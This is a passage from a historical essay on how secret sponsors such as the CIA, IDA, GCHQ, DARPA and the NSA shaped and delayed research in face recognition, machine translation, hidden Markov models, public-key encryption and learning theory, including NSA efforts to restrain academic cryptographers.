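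The memorial essay is also the best clue to what Bledsoe knew. If his colleagues had learned that the funder was an intelligence agency, they most likely learned it from him. He therefore probably knew that an intelligence agency was funding the work, and nobody has shown that the CIA deceived him. The published accounts don't establish when he learned which agency it was, or whether the people who marked the photographs knew.

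As far as the evidence shows, Bledsoe chose the problem, and his company needed the money. The form of the project reflected the sponsor's need. A general study of face recognition would not have had to treat the task as searching a file of photographs for one person, but an agency or police force with a large file and plenty of clerks would want that. Secrecy mainly affected other researchers, who had little published work to build on.

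### Georgetown and the Russian texts

The idea of translating by computer also came from outside the CIA. In 1949 Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, circulated a memorandum suggesting that a computer might treat a Russian text as English in code. A 1952 conference at MIT convinced Léon Dostert, a Georgetown University linguist who had organised the interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, that machine translation needed a public demonstration. He and IBM gave one in New York in January 1954. A computer with a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar translated several dozen carefully chosen Russian sentences. Dostert predicted that machine translation might be a reality in important fields within three to five years.

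The CIA's money came afterwards. In 1956 the National Science Foundation gave Georgetown a grant of about $100,000, and historians say the CIA supplied the funds. The agency eventually provided about $1.3 million of the roughly $20 million that the government spent on machine translation and related work up to the mid-1960s. Georgetown had one of the largest projects in the country, but the CIA was a minor funder of the field.

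The concealment was slight. The National Science Foundation was a real science agency, not a front organisation, although its name on a grant could have misled people about where the money came from. The CIA gave evidence at a House committee's hearings on machine translation in 1960. Other intelligence sponsors hardly hid their involvement. King (1959) describes a review that IBM held jointly with an "Intelligence Laboratory" that March, at which an experimental machine looked up the words of a Russian text and printed English equivalents. The same laboratory had paid the University of Washington to compile the word list.

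Georgetown's researchers also had some freedom to choose their methods. Dostert let several groups pursue rival approaches, and in 1960 one of them tested its program on a chemistry text of about 100,000 words. They had less choice of language, because Russian was what American intelligence analysts and scientists most needed to read and often couldn't. A linguist choosing a language for its theoretical interest, or a business choosing one for trade, might well have started with another.

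Because the work was public, it could also be criticised in public. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had organised the MIT conference, argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His example was "The box was in the pen", in a story about a child looking for a toy box. A reader knows that a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen, so "pen" must mean a playpen. A program with only a dictionary and a grammar could not know this, and Bar-Hillel thought it was hopeless to try to supply all such knowledge. He was right about the programs of his day but wrong about what computers could ever do, since modern language models handle his sentence easily.

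In 1964 the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, to advise them on machine translation. Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, found no shortage of human translators. It also found that machine translation, once people had corrected it, was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. When Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, correcting them took slightly longer than translating from scratch. ALPAC saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation and recommended supporting basic research in computational linguistics and tools for human translators instead.

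Most American funding for machine translation soon disappeared. Researchers complained that ALPAC had judged the subject only by the government's demand for translations from Russian, and they were largely right. A committee concerned with science, or with the needs of countries that had several official languages, might have reached a different conclusion. But the CIA had stopped funding Georgetown in 1963, three years before the report. Some users were satisfied with rough translations. A nuclear laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, ran the Georgetown system for years, and in 1970 the Air Force installed Systran, whose designer had worked at Georgetown.

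Machine translation research concentrated on Russian because its sponsors needed Russian translations, and it collapsed because they judged it against the service human translators already provided. The sponsors' money explains how quickly the field grew in the 1950s, but their secrecy explains almost none of this history. If the National Science Foundation had put the CIA's name on every grant, Georgetown would probably have written the same programs, unless some of its linguists had refused to take part.

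### Strategic Computing, in public

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme is a useful comparison because it had specific military goals and DARPA made almost no attempt to hide them. DARPA published the plan in October 1983, and by 1993 had spent roughly the $1 billion it had announced. The plan described what DARPA wanted from the pilot's assistant, the driverless vehicle and the battle management system, and how it expected AI to be useful in a war.

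Two DARPA officials wanted different things from the program, according to *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that Alex Roland and Philip Shiman wrote with DARPA funding. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to fund a broad base of better chips, computers and AI techniques and let applications follow. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would fund only something it could picture. The applications were partly a way to sell the research, and they also gave the armed services a reason to support it. But once they were in the plan, DARPA had to show progress on them. The driverless vehicle had to perform in public demonstrations, and in May 1985 it followed about a kilometre of road at walking pace.

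The plan drew an organised response within months. Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, writing for the new group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, published *Strategic Computing: An Assessment* in 1984. (Suchman was also one of the three researchers who studied the Pentagon's grant notices forty years later.) They thought the plan would push computer science further towards military work, but their main objection was technical. They argued that AI systems fail in conditions their designers did not foresee, which are common in war. Nobody can test a battle management system in a real war beforehand, and more computing power would not solve this problem.

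Ornstein, Smith and Suchman were especially worried about nuclear weapons. DARPA had suggested in its plan that defence against nuclear missiles might have to rely almost entirely on automated systems, because people could not react in time. They replied that this was a reason to give people more time, by political means if necessary, and that building faster machines would encourage governments to trust them in the situations where a mistake would do the most damage. They also feared that the promise of a technical solution would make a dangerous policy look safe.

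Critics did not make DARPA abandon the programme, and it later retreated from the showpiece projects more because of disappointing results and changes of management. But critics could argue about the goals before DARPA had spent most of the money, and researchers who disliked those goals could refuse to apply. The people Bledsoe asked to mark photographs may not have had that choice.

Researchers in Strategic Computing still pursued their own ideas. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon, which the programme funded to work on driverless vehicles, trained a small neural network called ALVINN to steer from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. It was a distant descendant of the perceptron, with an extra layer of units and a better way to adjust the weights. DARPA had asked for a vehicle that could follow a road but had not required it to use a neural network.

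DARPA's needs and the amount of money it provided were enough to set the direction of Strategic Computing without secrecy. DARPA publicly specified the program's military applications in more detail than the CIA seems to have given Bledsoe privately.

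## How long did secrecy hold knowledge back?

Secret sponsors mostly funded work on problems that researchers had already taken up, but they could keep the answers from everyone else. How much this held back knowledge depends on how soon someone outside found the same answers.

The hidden Markov model is the best case for measuring delay in AI. James and Janet Baker used this statistical method in DARPA's speech programme in the 1970s. Mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) code research centre in Princeton had developed the theory in the 1960s.

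### How a hidden Markov model works

A hidden Markov model describes a sequence that people can observe and a second sequence, which they cannot, that produced it. Stamp (2004), in *A Revealing Introduction to Hidden Markov Models*, explains it with tree rings. Suppose that every year long ago was either hot or cold, and that nobody recorded which. The chance of a hot year depends only on whether the year before was hot, and the size of a tree's growth ring depends only on that year's temperature:

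| This year | Next year hot | Next year cold | Small ring | Medium ring | Large ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Cold | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Suppose too that the first year had a 0.6 chance of being hot, and that a tree shows a small, a medium, a small and a large ring. One explanation is that the first three years were cold and the fourth was hot. Its probability is the chance of a cold first year times the chance of each later year's weather, given the year before, and of each ring, given that year's weather. That is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5, or about 0.0028. The probabilities of all 16 possible explanations add up to about 0.0096, so this one, the most likely, has a 29% chance of being right.

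A sequence of 100 years has about 10³⁰ possible explanations, too many to list. The forward algorithm avoids listing them by keeping only two running totals, one for each state. After the first ring, which is small, these are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for hot and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for cold. A hot second year could have followed either a hot or a cold first year, so its total is (0.06 × 0.7 + 0.28 × 0.4) × 0.4 = 0.0616, where the last 0.4 is the chance of a medium ring in a hot year. The algorithm needs only about 400 multiplications for 100 years.

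The harder problem is to estimate the numbers in the table when nobody knows them. The procedure now called the Baum-Welch algorithm starts from a guess, calculates the probability of each hidden state at each point, and treats those probabilities as fractional counts. With the table above as the guess, the four rings imply about 0.94 hot years among the first three, and about 0.41 changes from hot to cold. The estimated chance that a cold year follows a hot one therefore rises from 0.3 to 0.41 ÷ 0.94, or 0.44. The algorithm updates the other numbers in the same way and repeats the whole calculation until the estimates stop improving. It can stop at a poor answer, so *Hidden Markov Models for Vigenère Cryptanalysis* (Stamp, Di Troia and colleagues, 2018) recommends many random starts for breaking codes.

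The same method works for codes and speech because both have an observable sequence that depends on a hidden one. In a simple substitution cipher, which always replaces a given letter with the same other letter, the hidden states are the original letters and the observations are the cipher letters. The codebreaker already knows how often one English letter follows another, so the procedure only has to find the key, which is the list of which cipher letter stands for which original. In speech, the hidden states are roughly the successive parts of a word, and the observations are measurements of the sound. An engineer can train one model on recordings of "yes" and another on "no", then see which assigns a new recording the higher probability.

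In a paper for IDA, R. L. Cave and Lee Neuwirth tried the method on ordinary English. Stamp repeated their experiment on 50,000 characters of text, allowing two hidden states and giving the program no information about vowels or consonants. After 100 rounds, one state produced almost all the vowels and the spaces between words, and the other produced almost all the consonants. This result would clearly interest someone trying to break an unknown code.

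### From codes to speech

Lloyd Welch worked out the learning procedure at IDA in 1963. Jack Ferguson, a colleague who attended his talks that year, told the story by email in *A conversation with John (jack) Ferguson about Lloyd Welch* (2023). Welch had an intuitive argument for the procedure but no proof that it always improved the model. Leonard Baum spent the next couple of years looking for a proof. He had a programmer test the idea on many examples, and it worked every time. So he kept asking IDA's summer visitors for a proof until one of them, J. A. Eagon, found it.

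Baum and his colleagues published the theory in mathematical journals in 1966, 1967 and 1970. The titles of their papers mentioned Markov processes and a model for ecology, but not codes or speech. Ferguson says that government censors had to approve every paper and that it was fortunate Baum's got through. He adds that Baum and Welch never wrote an unclassified paper together, and declines to discuss classified papers.

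The Soviet engineer Ruslan Stratonovich had already openly published part of the method, a way to calculate the hidden states when the probabilities in the table were known. Ferguson says that Welch had not seen this work and that the learning procedure was new.

James Baker introduced the method to speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon in 1972, but accounts differ on where he learned it. Rabiner, in *First-Hand:The Hidden Markov Model*, says Baker had read Baum's papers. Janet Baker, writing in Speech Technology, says her husband used techniques learned at IDA. If she is right, the idea reached speech research partly through someone who had been at IDA, and the published papers may have mattered less than their dates suggest. The two also disagree about how the method reached IBM. Rabiner says the Bakers introduced it to Frederick Jelinek's group there, while Janet Baker says Jelinek, whose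 background was in information theory, developed it independently at about the same time.

Few others used it in the 1970s. Rabiner thinks the breakthrough came in 1980, when IDA got special permission to invite selected outsiders to Princeton, where Ferguson and his colleagues taught them the method. Each guest received a copy of the "Blue Book", a volume on the method's applications to text and speech that never circulated widely. Three guests came from Bell Laboratories, and two of them then lectured to colleagues there, including Rabiner.

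The April 1983 issue of the *Bell System Technical Journal* carried two papers on hidden Markov models by Rabiner, Stephen Levinson and Mohan Sondhi, and others followed in 1984 and 1985. In April 1988 Poritz, an IDA researcher, introduced the method at an open conference in *Hidden Markov models* (Poritz, 1988). Rabiner's tutorial appeared in February 1989. He says he wanted people to be able to use the method directly from the paper. By the early 1990s, hidden Markov models were the preferred approach to speech recognition.

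### How much of that was secrecy?

Welch's procedure took nearly 30 years to become standard in speech recognition, but secrecy explains only a small part of the delay. The core of the procedure was in print within about four years. Baum spent much of that time trying to prove that it worked, and even a university mathematician might have waited for the proof before publishing.

The method was also incomplete. According to Rabiner, the late-1970s version could handle only a fixed list of possible observations. This is fine for letters, but sound varies continuously, so engineers had to sort each moment of speech into one of a limited number of types and lose some of the detail. The Bell researchers worked out how to use continuous measurements. They also introduced a way to rescale the running totals, which otherwise become too small for a computer to store. In the tree-ring example, the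 probability of a particular sequence is about 0.01 after four years and would be around 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ after a thousand.

The cost and limited power of computers were also an obstacle. Janet Baker says other laboratories took 10 to 15 years to test, understand and apply the method, and she names cheaper and more powerful computers as a major reason for progress in speech technology generally. Her company wanted to sell general-purpose dictation of continuous speech, which did not arrive until 1997.

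Secrecy probably did the most harm between 1970 and 1980, after the theory was public. IDA's staff understood the method better than anyone and had persuasive examples of its use, but they needed special permission to teach it. The effect of one set of lectures on Bell Laboratories suggests that an open course in 1972 would have brought more people to the subject. It might have saved a few years, but probably not the full eight years to 1980, because the first students would have had slower computers and the same incomplete model.

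IDA also kept back extensions of the method. Ferguson says his colleagues did a good deal of unpublished work to extend it to other kinds of probability model. In 1977 the statisticians Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin published a general method of this kind, the EM algorithm, which is now one of the most widely used tools in statistics. Ferguson recalls that their remarks about the earlier work offended Baum, who replied rather severely. Baum could hardly defend his group's priority by citing papers he was not free to show. Without dates for the unpublished work, nobody can say how long outsiders had to wait for it.

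The history of the algorithm became public later than its mathematics. Welch described how he had developed the algorithm in a lecture published in December 2003 (Welch, 2003), and even then, according to Ferguson, he spoke vaguely.

### Turing's papers

Alan Turing wrote two papers on probability at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and GCHQ released them about 70 years later, in April 2012. The National Archives dates the longer one to between April 1941 and April 1942 because it gives Hitler's age as 52 in an example about life expectancy. The National Archives' *Paper on Statistics of Repetitions by Alan Turing* explains that GCHQ had kept the papers "because of continuing sensitivity". The Register (2012) quoted a GCHQ mathematician as saying that the agency had "squeezed the juice" out of them by then.

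Turing's basic idea was to multiply the odds that a guess is right by the strength of each new clue. Suppose a codebreaker puts those odds at 1 to 100, then finds a pattern that is 20 times as likely if the guess is right as if it is wrong. The odds become 20 to 100. A second, independent clue of the same strength makes them 400 to 100, or 4 to 1 in favour. A codebreaker can use this rule to decide which guesses are worth scarce machine time.

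The rule follows from a theorem that was already almost two centuries old, and outsiders had the general method within a decade, not after 70 years. Jack Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, explained this way of weighing evidence in a 1950 book without revealing how the codebreakers had used it. Outsiders learned only much later that it had worked on a large scale against real codes. Knowing this sooner might have persuaded sceptical statisticians to take the method more seriously. Good, who later worked for a time at IDA's centre in Princeton, was one of a few people who carried ideas between several secret and open institutions.

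### Public-key encryption

In the 1960s the armed forces struggled to manage the huge quantities of secret keys they needed for coded messages. James Ellis of GCHQ, like everyone else, assumed that two people could not communicate securely unless they already shared a secret. Ellis says in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he changed his mind after he came across a Bell Telephone report from 1944. Its unknown author had proposed that the person receiving a telephone call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver, who knew what had been added, could subtract it. Ellis realised that no shared secret was necessary if the receiver took part in the encryption. In January 1970 he wrote an internal report proving that this was possible in principle for written messages, but he had no practical way to do it.

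Clifford Cocks found a public-key encryption method in November 1973. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and sends only the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes, which are extremely hard to recover from the product. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described a slightly more general version, now called RSA, in April 1977.

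Ellis's colleague Malcolm Williamson devised another method, which lets two people create a shared key in public. With small numbers, it works like this:

1. Both agree openly on the numbers 3 and 17.
2. One secretly chooses 5, raises 3 to the power of 5, divides by 17 and announces the remainder, which is 5.
3. The other secretly chooses 7, does the same and announces 11.
4. The first raises 11 to the power of 5 and the second raises 5 to the power of 7. After dividing by 17, both have a remainder of 10, which is their key.

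An eavesdropper knows 3, 17, 5 and 11 but not the secret choices. The eavesdropper could try every possibility with numbers this small, but that is impractical when they have hundreds of digits. Williamson wrote up the method for GCHQ in August 1976, well after he had thought of it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published essentially the same method that November. They had suggested the general idea of public-key encryption earlier that year.

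GCHQ said nothing in public until December 1997, when it began to release six papers written between 1970 and 1987, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery in parallel. The announcement came nearly 28 years after Ellis's report, but the public had lacked the basic idea for only about six of those years, Cocks's method for about three and a half, and Williamson's for perhaps two or less.

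The public lost little in these years. Few civilians had computers that could communicate in 1970, and public-key encryption became common only with the web in the 1990s. Banks might have used it earlier. Mathematicians might also have had more time to look for weaknesses, although researchers working in the open hardly needed the head start, despite whatever pressure the NSA later put on Hellman's group.

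GCHQ may have lost more from its own secrecy. It needed nearly four years to get from Ellis's proof to a practical method, partly because, as he admits, his number theory was weak and he had to leave the problem to others. Researchers working in the open got from Diffie and Hellman's first paper to RSA in about ten months. With only one comparison, the difference could be luck, but it is what one would expect if secrecy limits how many people with the right skills hear about a problem.

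Schneier makes a similar criticism in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. He says that the British did not think of digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message and are now as important as the encryption itself. Soldiers needed them less than businesses that deal with strangers do. Schneier also says that the British did not see their discovery as a way to manage keys, but Ellis says that key management was the problem he started from. Ellis concedes that nobody in his closed community anticipated a third family of public-key codes, based on the knapsack problem in mathematics. These codes turned out to be weak, so GCHQ lost little by missing them.

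### Soviet institutes, closed and open

Soviet secrecy could restrict access even to a foreign book. According to Wikipedia's *Anatoly Kitov*, Kitov, an army engineer who became a pioneer of Soviet computing, read Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* in the secret library of a design bureau. Americans had been able to buy the book since 1948. The official Soviet attitude to such subjects was hostile. In May 1950, the science editor of the Literary Gazette mocked the American enthusiasm for computers (Gerovitch, 2015, *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*).

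Kitov later helped run the Defence Ministry's Computer Centre No. 1. In 1959 he wrote twice to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and in the second letter he proposed a national network of computer centres to serve both the economy and the armed forces. In this plan, known as the Red Book, he also sharply criticised the ministry for being slow to adopt computers. Levin writes in *Our Common Course* that senior army authorities rejected the plan. By mid-1960, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, Kitov had lost both his post and his Communist Party membership.

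Military secrecy did not suppress this idea, because Kitov had already made it public. He suggested a national computer network in a 1958 brochure for a mass readership, which appears in the museum's list of his work, *The main scientific publications*. The ministry refused to build the network and punished Kitov for criticising the ministry, but an open organisation could have done both. Peters (2009) writes in *Why the Soviet Internet Failed* that Kitov was apparently the first person anywhere to propose a national computer network for civilian use. He blames the failure of this and later Soviet schemes partly on agencies that fought each other over resources. Many accounts of Kitov's life come from admirers who want to show that the Soviet Union had the idea first, but they agree about the brochure and the dismissal.

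Other Soviet researchers, including Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis at the Institute of Automation and Remote Control in Moscow, published openly on machine learning throughout the 1960s. *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2015) starts with a paper on perceptrons that he and Vapnik submitted in February 1963. A month later, the head of the CIA's photo-interpretation centre was asking whether to support the perceptron. The Soviet paper was available in English in 1964, but nobody published an account of the CIA's tests until 2022.

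Vapnik and Chervonenkis's most important result concerns when a machine that has learned from examples will also do well on new cases. A learning program usually chooses the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on its examples. If it has enough rules to choose from, one may fit the examples perfectly by luck and then fail on new cases. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that this risk depends on how many different ways the rules can divide up a set of examples.

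Some rules separate points on a page with a straight line. They can divide three points in all eight possible ways, as long as the points do not lie on one line, so a perfect fit on three points is no evidence that the rule is right. But they can divide ten points in at most 92 of the 1,024 possible ways. The share shrinks towards zero as the set grows, so a rule that fits a large set of examples is unlikely to have done so by luck.

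Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1968) published this in *The uniform convergence of frequencies of the appearance of events*, a three-page paper in the Soviet Academy's proceedings. An American society published a translation the same year. Bottou (2013) writes in *In hindsight* that the paper's importance was noticed immediately, and quotes a 1969 review that called the results "very interesting". Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah, two mathematicians outside the Soviet Union, published the central counting result in 1972. People usually call this an independent discovery, but Bottou suspects that word of the Soviet paper had reached their circles. Even so, most machine-learning researchers did not take up the theory until the late 1980s and 1990s.

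Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theory gives a rough baseline for how long the hidden Markov model might have taken to spread without secrecy. Their theory was never secret, appeared in English almost at once and had a prominent reviewer, but it still took about 20 years to come into wide use. Baum's published theory took about as long. Difficult mathematics can go unused for that long for lack of computers, data and a readable explanation.

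| Result | Found | First published openly | Secret work released | Widely used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's methods for weighing evidence | By about 1942 | 1950 | 2012 | Long before release |
| Training a hidden Markov model | 1963 | 1966–1970 | Partly, to invited guests, in 1980 | Early 1990s |
| The idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 | 1997 | 1990s |
| Encryption with two secret primes | 1973 | 1977 | 1997 | 1990s |
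| Agreeing on a key in public | Between 1974 and 1976 | 1976 | 1997 | 1990s |
| Kitov's national computer network | By 1958 | 1958 | Not secret in outline | Never built |
| Vapnik and Chervonenkis's learning theory | 1966 or 1967 | 1968 | Never secret | 1990s |

The sources disagree on when the journal received the 1968 paper, which is why the table gives two years for it.

### The secrets nobody can count

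Outsiders caught up with the secret discoveries in the table within a decade, and usually much sooner, partly because people on both sides had similar training and faced similar problems. Diffie and Hellman could see without GCHQ's files that computer networks would make it hard to distribute keys. People also carried some ideas out of secret work, as Good did with Turing's and Baker may have done with Baum's.

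But these cases are a biased sample. Ellis says that cryptographers normally reveal their secrets only once it is clear that "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy". That usually happens because somebody outside has made the same discovery, so the agencies keep secret the discoveries that outsiders have not yet made.

Suppose an agency makes ten discoveries in a year. Outsiders make seven of the same discoveries within five years, and the agency eventually releases its papers on those. The other three are still secret after 50 years because nobody outside has found them. A historian who knew only about the seven would wrongly conclude that secrecy never delays knowledge by more than five years. Statisticians can adjust for waiting times that haven't ended, but they need to know how many there are, and only the agencies know that. Even the dates in the table could be wrong.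 Schneier pointed out in 1998 that no outsider knew whether the NSA had discovered public-key encryption before hearing about it from the British.

The sample also favours mathematics. Anyone with enough skill can rediscover a theorem, but outsiders may never repeat a test that an agency ran on its own secret photographs or recordings, because they have neither the material nor any reason to think the test would be useful.

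## Who decided what could be published? Cryptographers and the NSA, then DARPA after 2001

GCHQ could keep public-key encryption secret because its own employees had discovered it. The NSA had no such authority over Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who published the idea in 1976 without having seen any classified work on it. Over the next few years, people at the agency tried to restrain academic cryptographers through research grants, export law and patent law, and finally through polite requests. DARPA was in a stronger position after 2001 because it funded the research it wanted to protect.

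### Grants for research on codes

In June 1975 a scientist who had a National Science Foundation grant and also worked with the NSA told the foundation that only the NSA could lawfully fund research on codes. Fred Weingarten, a programme director there, held back new grants in the field while he checked. Within a week the foundation's lawyers replied that neither they nor the NSA's legal office knew of any such law, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

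Two NSA officials visited Weingarten in April 1977. One was David Boak, whose classified lectures of 1981 described the agency's worries about academic work on codes. The officials suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control of all cryptographic work. Weingarten said his lawyers had already ruled this out, and the officials dropped the point, remarking only that they would have to get a law passed. He agreed to send them grant proposals on codes for expert review, but he would not accept a recommendation to reject one unless the NSA could give its reasons.

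Three weeks later Boak's colleague Cecil Corry thanked the foundation for agreeing to consider "the security implications of grant applications". John Pasta, who ran the foundation's mathematics and computing division, told his superiors that he had not agreed to this. He then set out the terms in writing. The NSA's comments would go into the file like any other review, and applicants could have word-for-word copies without the reviewer's name. These terms protected applicants, because NSA reviewers who objected to a project on security grounds could hardly explain their objections in a document the applicant might read.

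The NSA's reviewers could also miss a threat, as they did when they approved a proposal by Ronald Rivest, who used the money to help develop RSA. In an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the NSA complained that the proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

### A warning about arms exports

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference where Hellman's group would speak. Meyer warned that publishing research on codes might break arms export law. The regulations treated code machines and technical data about them as munitions, and an article that foreigners could read might count as an export. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from the journal Science found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that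 he had written on his own initiative.

Hellman took the letter to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz. In a memo, Hellman conceded that secrecy about codes had been enormously useful in the Second World War, but argued that businesses now needed codes to protect their computers and that bad commercial codes would also threaten national security. He had earlier asked the NSA which subjects to avoid, and its staff would not tell him. Schwartz thought that publication was legal but could not guarantee that a court would agree. As Hellman remembers it, Schwartz told him that Stanford would defend him but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

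Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers. They wanted to go ahead, but after talking to their families they stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them. At MIT, Rivest followed his lawyers' advice to stop mailing copies of the RSA paper but later resumed, according to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*. Nobody was prosecuted.

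A letter with no official backing had delayed one paper and changed who presented two others. It had this effect because the law was vague and researchers could find out what it meant only by risking a trial. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers privately advised the president's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional where they restrained scientists from publishing their own ideas about codes. Hellman and Rivest needed to know this, but the government did not release the opinion. A House subcommittee made it public in February 1980. Inman, by then the NSA's director, told the subcommittee that he disagreed with it.

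### Two secrecy orders

Patent law gave the NSA much more direct power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the head of a defence agency can have the Patent Office forbid an inventor to disclose an invention, even one the government did not fund. The House Committee on Government Operations found that the patent commissioner could question such a request but not refuse it.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a device for encrypting computer data, partly with National Science Foundation money. A foundation linked to the university applied for a patent in October 1977. In April 1978, Davida learned that he could discuss the device only with federal agents, or face up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The Patent Office gave him no reason, end date or appeal procedure. He got the news by telephone, within earshot of several students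 waiting in his office. He also had to name everyone who had received his technical report, although the department's secretary might have sent it to anyone who asked.

At about the same time, Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a secrecy order on a cheap scrambler for telephone and radio conversations. Both cases reached the newspapers. Davida's chancellor protested, and Nicolai accused the NSA of wanting to keep bugging people's telephones. The Patent Office withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October.

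Inman blamed the order against Davida on a middle manager, who had tried to suppress material that was already public. Inman had approved the scrambler order himself after his reviewers disagreed, because he thought the agency should err on the side of security. From then on, a board of senior staff had to agree to any new request for an order.

Secrecy orders were rare for outsiders. In fiscal 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications and issued 243 secrecy orders, 200 of them on applications that already carried classification markings. The other 43 went to inventors or companies that may have had no warning. They had little recourse, since no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified. Only three appeals had reached the Commerce Department since 1958, and in each case the order was lifted before anyone ruled on the appeal.

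The power was also limited to people who sought patents. Inman said that if Davida had published in a journal, there would have been "no question of a secrecy order". An academic who wanted to avoid a secrecy order could therefore publish first and give up any profit from a patent.

### Who would pay Leonard Adleman?

In August 1980 an official at the National Science Foundation telephoned Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's three inventors, to say that it would not fund parts of his new proposal. The next day Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, telephoned and offered NSA funding for them. Adleman declined because he feared that the NSA would classify his results, or cut off his funding if he resisted. He called the arrangement "a very frightening collusion between agencies".

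Inman presented the offer as an ordinary change of funder, with some justification. In 1978 the foundation's director, Richard Atkinson, had suggested that the NSA start its own unclassified grants programme so that the foundation could support less of the sensitive work. But Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, writes that the NSA had judged that open publication of the likely results would seriously harm national security. If so, Adleman had good reason to worry about what would happen to his papers.

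The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that White House officials decided both agencies would fund cryptography. The foundation approved Adleman's grant in December 1980 but added a new condition. He had to report any results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided whether to classify them. If they did, he had to help them collect his notes.

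MIT refused this wording in Rivest's grant because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment. It negotiated different terms, and Rivest received the grant in September 1981. A university with fewer lawyers or less prestige might have signed the original version.

### Voluntary review

Inman also wanted an agreement with the whole field. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz. The group did not seek security clearances. Schwartz asked the others to accept on faith, for the time being, that some publications could endanger the country. In May the group voted seven to one to consider restraints on that assumption. It later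 rejected compulsory review, partly because its members could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

Under the system they adopted in early 1981:

1. The NSA told researchers which subjects concerned it.
2. Authors could send it a manuscript at the same time as they sent it to a journal.
3. The NSA would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any change or delay it wanted.
4. Authors who disagreed could ask for the opinion of a five-member committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
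5. Authors and journals could ignore the result, or never take part at all.

Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought a voluntary system might become compulsory, and he advised the NSA to protect the country by staying ahead of everyone else.

Landau reports that after about two years the NSA had received 35 papers and suggested "minor changes" in two. Wallerstein counts about 46 papers, says the NSA thought two had security implications, and reports that all parties were satisfied with the outcome. The totals probably come from different dates. By either count, the NSA objected to about one paper in 20. Only a few dozen researchers worked in the field, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year, so many of the researchers must have cooperated.

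These figures don't include papers that people decided not to write. A panel advising the National Science Foundation warned in 1981 that the review system would damage researchers' ability and willingness to stay at the forefront. But by 1996, the National Research Council saw no long-term chilling effect and described the review as still in operation. Inman, however, told Corrigan-Gibbs that it fell apart after a decade because cryptography had acquired so many uses.

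NSA officials were not satisfied either, because they feared that a major breakthrough might appear in print before they had read it. With hindsight, Inman thinks the danger was smaller than he expected, because foreign users were slow to adopt strong codes. He says that today he would be more interested in how quickly researchers could supply codes to protect companies' secrets, which was roughly Hellman's argument in 1977. His change of view counts against the restraints the NSA sought, although he could not have known then how slowly the codes would spread.

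### The 1982 report and the 1985 directive

In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, considered whether all of science needed such controls. Officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through universities. The panel agreed that the Soviets were acquiring a great deal of technology, but concluded that very little of it came from open science. It argued, according to the National Research Council's summary, that security through secrecy would chill research and eventually weaken the country.

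The panel wanted most university research to be unrestricted and a small part to be classified, with a narrow grey area between them. Research belonged in the grey area only if the technology was moving quickly towards application, had direct military uses or involved production methods that did, would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term benefit, and was not available from a country with weaker controls. A contract for such work could exclude people from certain countries and require authors to send papers to the agency and the publisher at the same time. The agency would have 60 days to request changes, but could insist on them only by classifying the work.

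The panel did not settle who would decide whether a project met these tests, and it could not easily have extended the cryptographers' system to other fields. Wallerstein, who wrote an appendix to the panel's report, pointed out that cryptography was a tiny field that the NSA understood thoroughly. No single agency could judge the military value of every paper in computing or materials science.

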